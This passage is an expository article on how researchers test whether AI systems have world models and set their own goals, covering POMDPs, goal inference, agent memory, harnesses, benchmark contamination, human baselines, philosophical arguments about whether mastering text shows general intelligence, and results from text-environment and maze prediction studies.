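# Tests of whether machines can simulate futures and pursue goals of their own, and how language models do on them

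## What these tests try to measure

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that engineers first train to predict text. Today they usually train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the network makes attempts and a reward signal strengthens whatever led to the good ones, so that it learns to reason at length and to use software tools. The familiar way to measure such a model is an exam: a question goes in, an answer comes out, and someone compares the answer with a key. From an exam one learns a good deal about what a model knows. One learns much less about whether it can predict what a world will do next, hold on to what it learned several hours ago, or work out what to aim at when nobody has told it. (Whether skill with text is itself evidence of general intelligence is a separate dispute.)

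Several research groups have built tests for these abilities. Most of the tests use an agent, which is a model that repeatedly receives an observation and picks an action. The agent's environment is the game, simulator or workspace it acts in.

### A small-scale model of the world

In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik observed that engineers routinely work out whether a bridge will hold a train before they build it. They describe the bridge in numbers, calculate other numbers from those, and translate the result back into a claim about the bridge. Craik pointed out that machines go through the same steps. Kelvin's tide predictor uses pulleys on levers to add together oscillations of different frequencies, and the sum follows the height of the tide. The machine looks nothing like the sea, but it has what Craik called a similar "relation-structure",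 meaning that it works the same way as the thing it imitates in the respects that matter at the time.

Craik then hypothesized that brains do this too. An organism with a "small-scale model" of outside reality and of its own possible actions can try out alternatives in its head, choose the best, and respond to a situation before it arrives. A creature without one can do little more than flinch from pain and reach for food, according to a 2026 article in Mint. Craik also warned that every working model is an analogy, so it is "bound somewhere to break down". It is therefore more useful to find out where a system's model fails, and whether the failure matters for what the system has to do, than to ask whether the model is perfect.

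AI researchers took up the idea of an internal model of the world early, dropped it, and later came back to it. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces this history from SHRDLU, a program of the late 1960s that answered questions about toy blocks on a table, through the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had given up on internal models by the late 1980s, to the present revival under the name "world model". Researchers still do not agree on what such a model contains or how to detect one. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, found researchers using the term for video generators, learned simulators, and systems that predict observations and actions together. According to the survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), researchers can report strong progress under one reading of the term that nobody can compare with progress under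 another.

Defining a world model by its function avoids most of this. A world model is whatever in a system lets it predict how an environment will change, including in response to the system's own actions. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) uses a similar definition. The model could be a separate program or be spread through a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Like a weather model, it doesn't need to copy every detail of its subject. But for the system to act on its predictions, they must be right about the consequences of actions, and realistic pictures are not evidence that they are. A video generator might produce a convincing clip of a robot arm pushing a cup and still have no usable information about what a harder push would do.

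### An environment, written down

To check predictions about a world, a researcher wants a world whose workings she knows exactly. The standard description is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, and a covered pot of rice on a stove is enough to explain it. (The covered pot comes from Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*.) They write an environment as five things:

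$$\langle S, A, O, T, \Omega \rangle$$

$S$ is the set of possible states. A state is everything that is true of the environment at a moment: how soft the rice is, how much water remains, how hot the burner is, whether the lid is on. $A$ is the set of actions, such as turning the knob, lifting the lid, or waiting. $T$, the transition function, takes a state and an action and gives the probability of each possible next state. If the cook turns the burner up when only a little water is left, the pot will probably, though not certainly, soon be dry. $O$ is the set of observations, the part the cook actually gets: steam, a hiss, a smell of burning. And $\Omega$, the observation function, gives the probability of each observation, again from the state and the action. (Zhu has the observation depend on the state alone, which comes to much the same thing if the position of the lid is part of the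 state.)

"Markov" means that $T$ needs only the present state and the action. How the pot got into its present state makes no difference to what happens next, once one knows everything about that state. The cook doesn't know everything about it, and this is the "partially observable" part. A thin wisp of steam after three minutes means that the water hasn't boiled yet. The same wisp after twenty-five minutes may mean that the water has nearly gone. The observation is identical and the state is quite different, and only a cook who remembers when she lit the burner can tell which is which. So an agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, has to work from the whole history of observations and actions:

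$$h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_t)$$

Zhu's second reason for keeping the history is that past changes show how a particular stove behaves. In an unfamiliar kitchen, that would help even if the pot were glass and its contents visible.

In these terms, a world model is a learned stand-in for $T$ and $\Omega$. To look several steps ahead, an agent applies the model repeatedly. It predicts the next state, treats that prediction as the current state, and predicts again. This chain of predictions is called a rollout, and an early mistake carries into every later step. Researchers can compare a rollout with what actually happens. They can also ask what Warrier and colleagues call "environment-level queries", whose answers depend on how the whole environment works, not on one observed run of it.

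The five-part description doesn't include what the cook wants. Warrier and colleagues leave this out on purpose so that, in their test, the agent can explore a small world without a reward before it answers questions about it. Zhu includes it as a task $g$, with a reward function $r_g(s,a)$ that measures progress, and assumes that someone gives the agent the task. Many disagreements about "autonomous" AI depend on that assumption.

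### Who sets the goal

*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) defines a goal as a pair, $g = (z_g, R_g)$, where $z_g$ is a compact representation of what the agent is trying to achieve and $R_g$ is a function that measures its progress. One can then ask where each part comes from.

Usually the experimenter supplies both the goal and a way to check whether it has been met. For example, a cook is told to make the rice soft, and anyone can bite a grain to check. The cook is pursuing a stated goal, however hard the cooking is.

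Goal inference is working out an objective that someone else has set but not stated, so there is a right answer. For example, a cook who finds half-chopped onions and a pan of warming stock in a host's kitchen might have to work out what the host was planning to make for dinner. Goal selection is choosing among goals that are already available, such as picking one dish from a menu of six. Goal generation is inventing a goal that nobody set or listed, which includes deciding what would count as achieving it. Colas and colleagues use "autotelic", from the Greek for "self" and "end", to describe agents that set their own goals and pursue them for their own sake. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning Problems for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (2023) requires the process that generates the goals to be fully internal to the agent. A language model that invents a goal because a prompt told it to is an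 awkward case, since the goal may come from the model but the prompt led it to invent one.

Test designers' terms do not always match these distinctions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known series of puzzle tests, lists "goal-setting" among the abilities that its newest test measures, and describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) as identifying desirable future states without explicit instructions. The test consists of small games without a rulebook. But the designers fixed a win condition for every level in advance, and the prompt gives the model the goal of winning without specifying what winning consists of. The test therefore measures a demanding form of goal inference, and a perfect score would not show what the same system would do in a game that had no win condition.

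In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) argue that nearly all tests impose the goal and so cannot study how anyone picks one. In their test, the player of an alchemy game decides which potion to try to brew. There are only six potions, to keep the analysis manageable, so the test measures how players select goals but not how they generate them. The prompt also instructs the model to pick a potion on every trial, so choosing a goal is itself part of the assigned task.

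A test of one degree of self-direction therefore doesn't measure the next. A system that discovers every hidden win condition might do nothing when there are none to find, and one that chooses sensibly from a list of options might never add one of its own. Success at a higher degree doesn't guarantee success at a lower one either, since a system that constantly invents goals could still be very bad at guessing a person's goals.

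### Where an agent keeps what it learns

An agent must store its history to reason from it. The survey *AI Meets Brain* (2025) lists three places where a language-model agent can do this: the context window, an external store, and the network's weights.

The context window is the text that the model can read while it produces its next output. The model can use anything in the window immediately, and can learn the rules of a new game from it without any change to the network. But the window is finite, and the review *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that its contents disappear when it resets or the process stops, unless something has copied them elsewhere. Coding agents deal with this by saving drafts and the state of their terminal outside the prompt, so that they can resume a job instead of reconstructing it.

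Saved files like these are the external store, which can be anything from a page of notes to a large database. Notes survive a reset, and a person can read and correct them. They help only if the agent wrote down the right thing and looks it up at the right time.

Changing the weights means training the network further, after which it needs no lookup. However, the survey *Learning to Remember* (2026) notes that what the network has learned becomes harder to inspect and edit. The experiments in *Route to Remember* (2026) showed two more drawbacks: facts about a user that the researchers had trained into the weights became harder for the model to recall as they aged, and the model could not detect when a fact had never been recorded. To address this, the researchers also kept a text store and checked the model's answers against it.

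What a test measures depends on which of these places it leaves open. Warrier and colleagues give the model its full interaction history at every step, and Molinaro and colleagues append each choice to the next prompt, so the model never has to decide what to remember. If it does well, it has learned within its context window, but the test doesn't show whether it would retain any of that the next day. The difference matters more over a longer horizon (the number of steps or length of time over which the agent has to keep up a task), because the history eventually no longer fits in the context window.

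### What else goes into a score

The software that feeds the model its observations, manages its memory and carries out its moves is called the harness. (Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "harness" only for the loop that calls the model, handles its tools and decides when to stop, and "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions. Others use "harness" for all of these.) Any score depends on both the model and the harness, and sometimes it is due to the harness rather than the model. The ARC Prize Foundation demonstrated this with a harness that completes every public ARC-AGI-3 game by replaying the moves of human players. A programmer who has seen the games can also help the model more subtly, by building hints about strategy into the harness.

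For this reason, the foundation's policy in April 2026 was to use no harness for official scores and to give every model the same short prompt and no tools. The policy still allowed whatever was needed to relay the pictures and moves, but it excluded help designed with the games in mind. This is reasonable, but what counts as outside help changes over time. The foundation notes in *ARC-AGI-3* that step-by-step reasoning began as an outside technique, and that OpenAI later built it into the models it sells. The foundation expects the best harness ideas to be built into models too.

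Contamination is the presence of test items, or many close copies of them, in a model's training data. Keeping the items secret mostly prevents exact copies, but close copies are harder to rule out. A developer can have a model write new puzzles in the style of a test and solve them, check the solutions automatically, and train on the successful reasoning. Repeating this can produce millions of puzzles, so many that the secret ones contain little that is new. The foundation believes this happened to its two earlier tests, by accident or on purpose. Part of its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, given grids of plain integers, referred in its reasoning to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC puzzles use those colours for those numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the test's name. This is good evidence that the model's training data included ARC material, but it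 doesn't show how much that affected its score.

So test designers now keep some material private and try to make it different in kind from what they publish. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 private ones, and its designers gave the private games mechanics that overlap little with those of the public games. Warrier and colleagues also keep some of their problems private.

A human baseline is the human result against which a machine's score is compared, and it depends on decisions about who is tested and how. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, developers who cite a baseline should state the number of participants, their qualifications, the recruitment method, the test conditions, and the summary statistic used.

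The last item can matter most. Warrier and colleagues collected 20 attempts at each problem from people they recruited online, and took the 80th-percentile score on each problem as "human". They chose this percentile because online participants vary a lot in effort, and they wanted to represent an average person who was paying attention. But if five of the twenty people solve a problem scored either 0 or 1, the 80th percentile is 1. If every problem went like that, with a different five succeeding each time, the typical participant would score 25% and the baseline would be 100%. The people also played against a running clock, while the models had no time limit on each step.

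The ARC Prize Foundation tested each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two of them finished it. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that somebody has solved each game, not that an ordinary person would solve them all.

### What passing could mean

In a hypothetical game with ten levels, a typical person finishes eight, using about 30 moves on each. One system finishes all ten but uses 150 moves per level, while another finishes eight at 30 moves each. Which of them passes depends on whether the test scores levels finished, moves used, or both.

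Whether each system passes depends on how passing is defined. If it means reaching a fixed score, such as the 85% that the foundation required for the grand prize in its earlier contests, the first system passes and the second fails. If it means matching an average person's results, both pass. If it means matching a person's efficiency, the second passes and the first fails because it is five times too slow.

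A fixed score is public in advance and does not depend on who was tested, but 85% is an arbitrary threshold unless one also knows how people do. Comparison with an average person supplies that information but has all the problems of the human baseline. *ARC-AGI-3* uses efficiency as its standard: a system beats the test when it needs no more actions than the human baseline on games it has never seen, averaged over the private set. This prevents a system from passing by trying everything. But the foundation counts only actions that affect the game, not the reasoning between them, so a system that deliberated for an hour over each click could get the same score as a person who took two seconds.

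None of these standards fits the choice of goals well, because none of the six potions on the list is the correct one to want. Molinaro and colleagues compare the models' choices with those of 175 people, looking at both the average and the spread. A model succeeds by choosing goals the way people do, so it could brew its chosen potion every time and still fail.

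## Why mastery of text does not by itself establish general intelligence

Language models now get more than 90% of the answers right on popular exams such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test in subjects from law to physics. The figure comes from *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), in which the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and many contributors introduced a harder exam. Most people would call a person with such marks intelligent. The argument for more caution about a machine goes like this:

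1. A system can score highly on text tasks by storing patterns from text and interpolating between them, which means working out answers that lie close to stored ones.
2. General intelligence requires coping with situations that the stored patterns don't cover.
3. So high scores on text tasks do not by themselves establish general intelligence.

The claim that mastery of text does not establish general intelligence is much weaker than the claim that general intelligence is absent. If exam questions leaked, a student's high mark no longer proves that she understands the subject, but she may still understand it. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) go further in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, arguing that general intelligence in machines is mathematically impossible because people are complex systems whose behaviour no model that anyone can build will capture. The three steps don't support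 that claim, so it needs its own defence. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) takes an intermediate position, arguing that rising benchmark scores are not evidence that a system meets the requirements of general intelligence, because existing benchmarks don't assess all of them. Even this goes further than the three steps do, since a high score could be some evidence without being enough.

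### Replies recorded on tape

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that relies entirely on stored conversations. Programmers write down every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one side's contributions make sense, and store them all on tape. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge's next sentence, the machine looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and it continues this way for the rest of the hour. It can reply sensibly to anything the judge types, but in Block's view it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers thought of every clever reply it gives.

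Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process behind it. In one of his examples, Jones seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once, but he is copying each grandmaster's moves to the other board. The quality of the moves is therefore not evidence of Jones's own ability.

The obvious objection is that nobody could build the tape machine. Block took an estimate that there are about $10^{30}$ grammatical English sentences of twenty words, supposed ("utterly arbitrarily", he admitted) that $10^{15}$ of them make sense, and allowed 100 sentences for an hour's conversation:

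$$(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$$

Block's machine would have to store about $10^{1500}$ conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answered that the machine only has to be logically possible. That is a good answer to the view he was attacking, which defined intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly, because one possible counterexample is enough to refute a definition. It helps much less in explaining how an actual machine works. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, had 175 billion weights. Even if each weight held an entire conversation, the model would cover only about $10^{11}$ of the $10^{1500}$. So a network that can discuss almost anything must produce its replies by a far more compact method than looking them up.

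The compact method is not necessarily intelligence, as Block anticipated. Real people in long conversations misread sentences, get bored and ramble. A machine that only has to do as well as they do might need only a modest number of stored conversations and a set of tricks. Block modeled the tricks on a program of about two hundred lines by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and answering with stock questions. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

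The size objection therefore rules out pure storage, but it does not rule out a more realistic version of premise 1, in which a system combines storage with a limited ability to extend what is stored. The philosopher Tim Maudlin goes further in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* at Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers. He thinks language models have proved that an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers without being larger than the visible universe. But they prove this only if they are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

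### Skill that money can buy

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, who devised the ARC puzzles, built his account of intelligence around how far a system can generalize beyond what it has stored. He gives the example of a hashtable, a simple data structure that here pairs each stored game situation with a suitable move. Given a new situation, the table finds the most similar stored one and plays its move. Such a table can "solve" any video game for which an engineer can generate unlimited training data. It even generalizes, since it handles situations that are not in storage, but only those close to its data. More data fills the gaps between stored situations but does not let the table generalize further from each one.

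Chollet calls this ability to handle new examples of a familiar kind local generalization. Broad generalization covers a whole area of activity, including situations the designers did not foresee. His example is a robot that can walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee. Extreme generalization extends to new tasks that share only abstract features with anything the system has met before. When he wrote, he thought only living things showed it.

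On this account, intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and skill at a task is an output of it. In people the two go together. No one is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it with abilities that would have worked on many other things. A machine can gain the skill without those abilities if an engineer writes the knowledge in by hand or supplies more training data. OpenAI Five, which played a restricted version of the video game Dota 2, beat top human players after 45,000 years of practice. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

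*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a short dialogue about Chollet's definition, accepts that acquiring skills efficiently is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it is everything people mean by the word. The doubt is reasonable, but it does not undermine premise 2, which needs only the weaker claim that coping with the unfamiliar is necessary for general intelligence. Even people who believe that machines already have general intelligence tend to describe it as flexible competence.

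It is harder to say whether today's language models are like the hashtable. In 2019, Chollet thought the evidence suggested that neural networks in general were, but he allowed that later research might show otherwise. One test, GSM-Symbolic, changes the names and numbers in familiar school mathematics problems to check whether scores fall. People have often cited its results as proof that language models do not really reason. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-examined that test and found no basis for definitive claims in either direction without more rigorous statistics. This weakens the case that models merely match patterns, but not premise 1, which needs only that stored patterns are a plausible explanation of a high score. The evidence that models had absorbed earlier ARC puzzles shows that stored patterns sometimes are a plausible explanation.

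Another objection is that language models no longer learn only from patterns in text. The University of Western Australia's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* described them in February 2026 as systems that learn statistical patterns from text, but current models also learn by reinforcement. When a coding model is trained this way, for example, the reward can depend on whether its program works, regardless of how closely the program resembles anything a person wrote.

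But the argument also applies to patterns that don't come from text. OpenAI Five also learned by reinforcement, and Chollet himself cites it as an example of skill that failed to carry over. A developer who can generate and check millions of practice tasks, as with ARC-style puzzles, may get a model to score very highly on tasks of that kind. How well the model will do on kinds of task it never practised remains an open question.

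### What an octopus could learn from telegrams

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller have a different worry, which is that text leaves out the world it describes. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), they imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands who send each other messages over an undersea telegraph cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands or anything on them, but it is extremely good at statistics and eventually learns to predict how one castaway will answer the other. It then cuts the cable and answers in his place. It handles small talk well. But when the remaining castaway reports that an angry bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus cannot help, because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

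Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between words and what speakers use them to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. They conclude that a system trained only on words has no way to learn meaning.

The bear question in Bender and Koller's octopus thought experiment is now a weak test for language models. The octopus overheard only two people, whereas a language model trains on a large part of what humanity has written, including plenty about bears and sticks, so it could probably offer usable advice. Bender and Koller could answer that the advice was already in the text, and that the test should use a danger nobody has ever described. That reply is fair, and it turns their argument into a demand for unfamiliar questions, much like Chollet's.

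A deeper reply is that predicting text well enough may require a model of whatever the text is about. For example, there are roughly $10^{40}$ pairs of twenty-digit numbers, so hardly any of the possible additions can have appeared in any training data. A network that reliably completes them must contain something that adds, even though training rewarded it only for predicting digits. By the same reasoning, a network that could correctly continue any description of a pot of rice on a stove, including ones where the cook does something unusual, would need something that tracks water and heat.

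The reply is convincing for addition but less so for cooking rice, because most writing about cooking describes ordinary cooking. A network could predict nearly all of it using rough rules of thumb that fail when someone does something unusual. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether training on text has produced a usable model of a particular world, and researchers have examined both what networks predict and their internal structure.

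Ali Hasan, another commenter on Daily Nous, raises the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room" thought experiment. Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for handling the symbols, without understanding a word. If Searle is right, even a system that predicted everything correctly might not understand what it predicted. But prediction is itself one of the abilities at issue, and researchers can measure it without first settling what understanding is.

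In his position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that a system plans by imagining possible sequences of actions, predicting where each would lead and choosing the one with the best predicted result. He said this requires a learned predictive model of the world, and proposed training one largely on sensory data such as video. The model would predict an abstract summary of what comes next instead of every pixel. He doubted that making text predictors larger would give them the same ability to plan.

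The first half of LeCun's case, that planning requires a world model, is hard to dispute. Craik made essentially the same point about engineers and bridges, and if a world model is defined by its function, planning in this sense requires one by definition. The second half is an empirical bet that training on text, even with reinforcement learning added, will not produce a good enough model. A language model that planned well in unfamiliar environments would be strong evidence against this, even if nobody could say where in the network the planning happened.

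### Why the same behaviour can count for more in a person

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a Nature comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that it does. They based their case on the fact that we judge other people intelligent without examining their brains. Instead, "we infer it from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving", they wrote in a passage quoted by Daily Nous, and they asked that machines be judged the same way.

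Johnson, describing the comment for the University of California, reports that it sorts the evidence into three increasingly demanding tiers. The lowest is conversation good enough to pass a Turing test. The next includes gold-medal performance in academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which almost no human achieves. Chen and his colleagues hold that leading language models have reached the first two tiers, and that this is already more than anyone asks of an individual person.

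Their critics mostly deny that the two cases are alike. For Maudlin, inferring intelligence from behaviour is a search for the best explanation, so it should use everything one knows, including how the system came about. A shopper can tell fruit at a glance, but not if she knows that someone has been filling the shops with very good wax apples. Bayes' rule makes the point precisely. Let $G$ be the hypothesis that a system has general intelligence and $s$ the fact that it got a high score. Then

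$$\frac{P(G \mid s)}{P(\text{not } G \mid s)} = \frac{P(s \mid G)}{P(s \mid \text{not } G)} \times \frac{P(G)}{P(\text{not } G)}$$

The score changes the odds only through the first fraction on the right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a generally intelligent candidate would get a high score nine times out of ten. If a person who has never seen similar questions lacks general intelligence, she might do so one time in a hundred, so her high score multiplies the odds by 90. If a machine that has trained on millions of similar questions lacks general intelligence, it might do so eight times out of ten, so its high score multiplies the odds by about 1.1. The same rule produces both results, and it is not biased against machines.

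But this also shows that Chen and his colleagues need successes that stored patterns would be unlikely to produce. Their lower tier doesn't provide them. Johnson mentions an experiment of March 2025 in which judges took the model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans. Judges who find a machine more human than the humans have a mistaken idea of how people write, and a system could exploit that idea without much intelligence. Success on newly written olympiad problems is much better evidence, because a model can't have learned those problems already, although it may have learned similar ones.

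In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of an answer he published in Nature with Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro, Marcus is unimpressed even by proofs of open mathematical problems. The three regard these proofs as the product of fast searches that recombine existing techniques. That may be so, but human mathematicians also recombine existing techniques, and an open problem has no published solution to copy, so a correct proof is real evidence that a system can cope with something new. However, mathematics has explicit rules and a computer can often check the result, so such a proof is weak evidence of what the same system would do where nobody had told it the rules.

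Marcus and his colleagues give a more telling example, a study in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The models often reached the same verdicts as people. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or hold back, while the models tended to answer confidently even when the uncertainty was explicit in the material. Marcus and his colleagues conclude that similar outputs can hide different processes, and that behavioural similarity alone provides no insight into the process. The study supports the first conclusion but not the second, because the researchers found the difference by looking at more behaviour, namely how confidence varied with the evidence. This is a reason to design better behavioural tests rather than to give up on them.

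Vannacci (2026) gives a more radical answer in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature. He argues that nobody yet fully understands how human minds work, but engineers know how language models work because they built them to predict tokens (the words and word fragments that a model outputs). In his view, that mechanism explains the models' behaviour without any appeal to intelligence, so establishing general intelligence in a machine would require showing behaviour that its known mechanism cannot fully explain.

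If a machine counted as intelligent only when its mechanism could not fully explain its behaviour, no machine could qualify, and a complete neuroscience would disqualify people too. Saying that a language model "predicts tokens" also describes its task but not its method. A tape of stored conversations and a program that does arithmetic might both predict tokens, and the argument is about the difference between their methods. Block himself did not think that being designed rules out being intelligent. He wrote that if engineers gave a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, the intelligence it displayed would be its own.

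In the passages of their Nature comment quoted on Daily Nous, Chen and his colleagues accept that language models do not form independent goals. They argue that intelligence doesn't require this, because an oracle that only ever answered questions could still be intelligent. Will Conner objects in the Daily Nous comments that a *generally* intelligent system plausibly has to form new goals when its situation changes. Chollet's definition doesn't settle the question, because according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), it does not depend on whether a system sets its own goals. The disagreement is partly about the meaning of "intelligent", but an oracle that might deserve the word would still be useless for a job in which nobody knows what to ask.

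The comment also concedes that models need far more examples than children do. It answers that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level is as good as one who took a year. This is true of their chess, but the time each took is the relevant evidence for predicting which of them will learn an unfamiliar game faster.

### What a test needs in order to answer the argument

By Bayes' rule, a good test is one that a system without the ability would rarely pass. Each version of the argument describes a way to pass without the ability, so each suggests something to build into the test.

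Chollet's remedy is to use tasks that are new to both the system and its developers. Otherwise the developers can solve the problem themselves and write the solution into the program, as the programmer of ANALOGY did in the 1960s with the geometric puzzles found in intelligence tests. The rule comes from psychology, whose intelligence tests assume that people have not practised for them. Chollet's borrowing is unusual, since *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls it surprising that AI researchers have mostly debated general intelligence without referring to the research on human intelligence. Difficult tasks are no substitute for new ones, because the answer to a question that nearly every expert gets wrong can still be in a journal article that the model was trained on.

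A test needs more than new examples if the rule that produces them is public. CoinRun and Obstacle Tower, two video-game tests for learning systems, tested each system on levels it had never seen. But Chollet pointed out that developers had access to the programs that generated the levels, and could make as many practice levels as they liked. So a test has to hide the rules of the environment as well as the levels. The system then has to discover the rules during the test instead of applying rules it was given in advance.

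A system has to be able to try things to discover rules, so the test should be interactive. An exam's questions are the same whatever the candidate answers, but in an environment each action affects what happens next. With six possible actions at each step, there are $6^{50}$, or about $8 \times 10^{38}$, different ways to spend fifty steps, which is too many to store a response to each. That does not rule out success by a simple fixed rule, since a thermostat handles endless different temperature histories with one. More importantly, an interactive test requires the system to decide what to find out and then check whether it was right, which the octopus could not do with bears or sticks.

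Even when a test hides its rules and lets a system experiment freely, brute force can still succeed, so the score has to reflect efficiency as well as success, as it does in ARC-AGI-3. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of systems built for the ARC puzzles, found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. It measured efficiency by running cost, which also depends on the price of computing. Counting the actions or examples a system needs is closer to what Chollet meant by efficiency.

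In 1981, Block imagined a defender of the Turing test adding a related condition, that the machine must avoid an explosion in the amount of searching it does. He replied that anyone who adds such a condition has already agreed that the process matters as well as the output. Test designers can accept this, since their aim is to tell one process from another. However, scoring by efficiency counts only what the system does during the test and leaves out everything it practised beforehand. A model that masters a game in thirty moves might be a quick learner, or might have played ten thousand games very much like it, so the score means little unless the game really is new.

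A test could have all of these features and still be too narrow. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises this concern about Chollet's own approach, which may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle instead of general intelligence. If a system learned dozens of unfamiliar grid games as quickly as people do, its skill at grid games could no longer be dismissed as stored text patterns. Researchers would still have to test it in kitchens or on month-long projects before extending that conclusion to those kinds of environments.

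## Asking a model to predict what an action will do

The most direct test of a world model is to describe a situation, name an action and ask what happens next. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this in five text-only environments, where an agent reads descriptions and types commands. ALFWorld is a simulated home, where a typical task is to cool a cup and put it in a coffee machine (The Decoder, *LLMs could serve as world models for training AI agents, study finds*). SciWorld is a science laboratory, TextWorld is a set of puzzle stories, WebShop is an imitation online shop, and StableToolBench is a collection of software tools that respond to requests.

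### Writing the next observation

For most of the environments, the researchers recorded GPT-4o attempting tasks. They then picked a point in a recording and gave a language model the opening description, every action and response so far, and the agent's next action. The model had to write the environment's response and mark whether the task was now complete. If the agent opened a drawer, for example, the model had to list its contents. The agent could only guess at those, so in ALFWorld and SciWorld the researchers also gave the model a full description of the starting state, including hidden objects.

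In the notation of the covered pot example, the model predicts the next observation $o_{t+1}$ from the history $h_t$ and the action $a_t$. The model doesn't have to report the state, but if the agent took a lamp out of the drawer ten moves ago, it will get the drawer's contents wrong unless it has kept track of them.

Li and colleagues counted a prediction as correct only if both the response and the completion mark exactly matched the real ones. They tested models with a prompt alone, with three worked examples in the prompt, and after further training (fine-tuning) on tens of thousands of recorded runs from the same environment.

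| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 64.7% | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld | 56.8% | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld | 17.7% | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| WebShop | 58.8% | 56.7% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench | 0% | 0% | 48.9% |

Qwen2.5-7B is a small model, with about 7 billion weights. Llama-3.1-8B, which is about the same size, did almost exactly as well after the same training.

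Exact match is easy to compute and requires no judgment, but it can make a model look worse or better than it is. It can mark a correct prediction wrong when an environment has several ways to describe the same state, as TextWorld does. GPT-5's results also suggest that wording matters a lot. With no examples, GPT-5 scored 35% in ALFWorld, below the much weaker GPT-4o-mini. With three examples, it scored 67%. Three examples can't teach a model much about houses, but they do show it the wording ALFWorld uses.

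Exact match overstates a model's ability when an action changes little, because the model can score by repeating the previous state. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of world models that work in text, describes an earlier test on text games, ByteSized32, in which even strong models did only modestly on nontrivial transitions. They had particular trouble with arithmetic and with changes the environment makes by itself, such as water boiling away.

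The fine-tuned scores show that a small language model can learn a household simulator from 40,000 recorded runs. Unlike the prompted scores, they don't measure how well the model understood households before that training. The learned simulator also worked for new floor plans and new types of room, where agents succeeded about as often in the simulated home as in the real ALFWorld. In Chollet's terms this is still local generalization, because the same program runs all of those homes.

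### Mazes the network has never seen

Potapov (2026), in *AGI Maze Prediction Datasets*, makes the question of memorization easier to study by using very small worlds and keeping the training mazes apart from the test mazes. His networks are small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) that he trains from scratch. His results therefore say something about how such networks learn, but nothing directly about Claude or GPT. In one task the network sees a map and a single move and gives the player's new position. In another it sees only the starting map and up to eight moves, and gives the final position. In a third it predicts the text that the maze returns after each move, such as a message that a wall is in the way. (An earlier version had language models explore the mazes themselves.)

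With 2,211 training examples, a plain transformer predicted single moves perfectly in new 3×3 mazes. In 4×5 mazes, where the rules are the same, 2,215 examples gave only 82.5% accuracy, and the network needed 6,758 to reach 100%. A person who understands that walls block movement doesn't have to relearn this on a larger board. Potapov suspects that the network learned an approximation that fits familiar boards instead of a reusable rule, though he didn't look inside the network to check.

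He then gave the network a grid-shaped memory that it could update after every move. Accuracy rose from 95.1% to 100% for two moves in 4×4 mazes, and from 88.1% to 97.3% in mazes with rivers that carry the player along. A network with additional memory but no grid did slightly worse than the plain network, so extra capacity doesn't explain the gain. But an engineer built knowledge about mazes into the network by supplying the grid, which might not help with tasks involving contracts or recipes. Potapov also used the same held-out mazes to choose between models and to report results, which may have slightly inflated the scores.

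### Small errors over many steps

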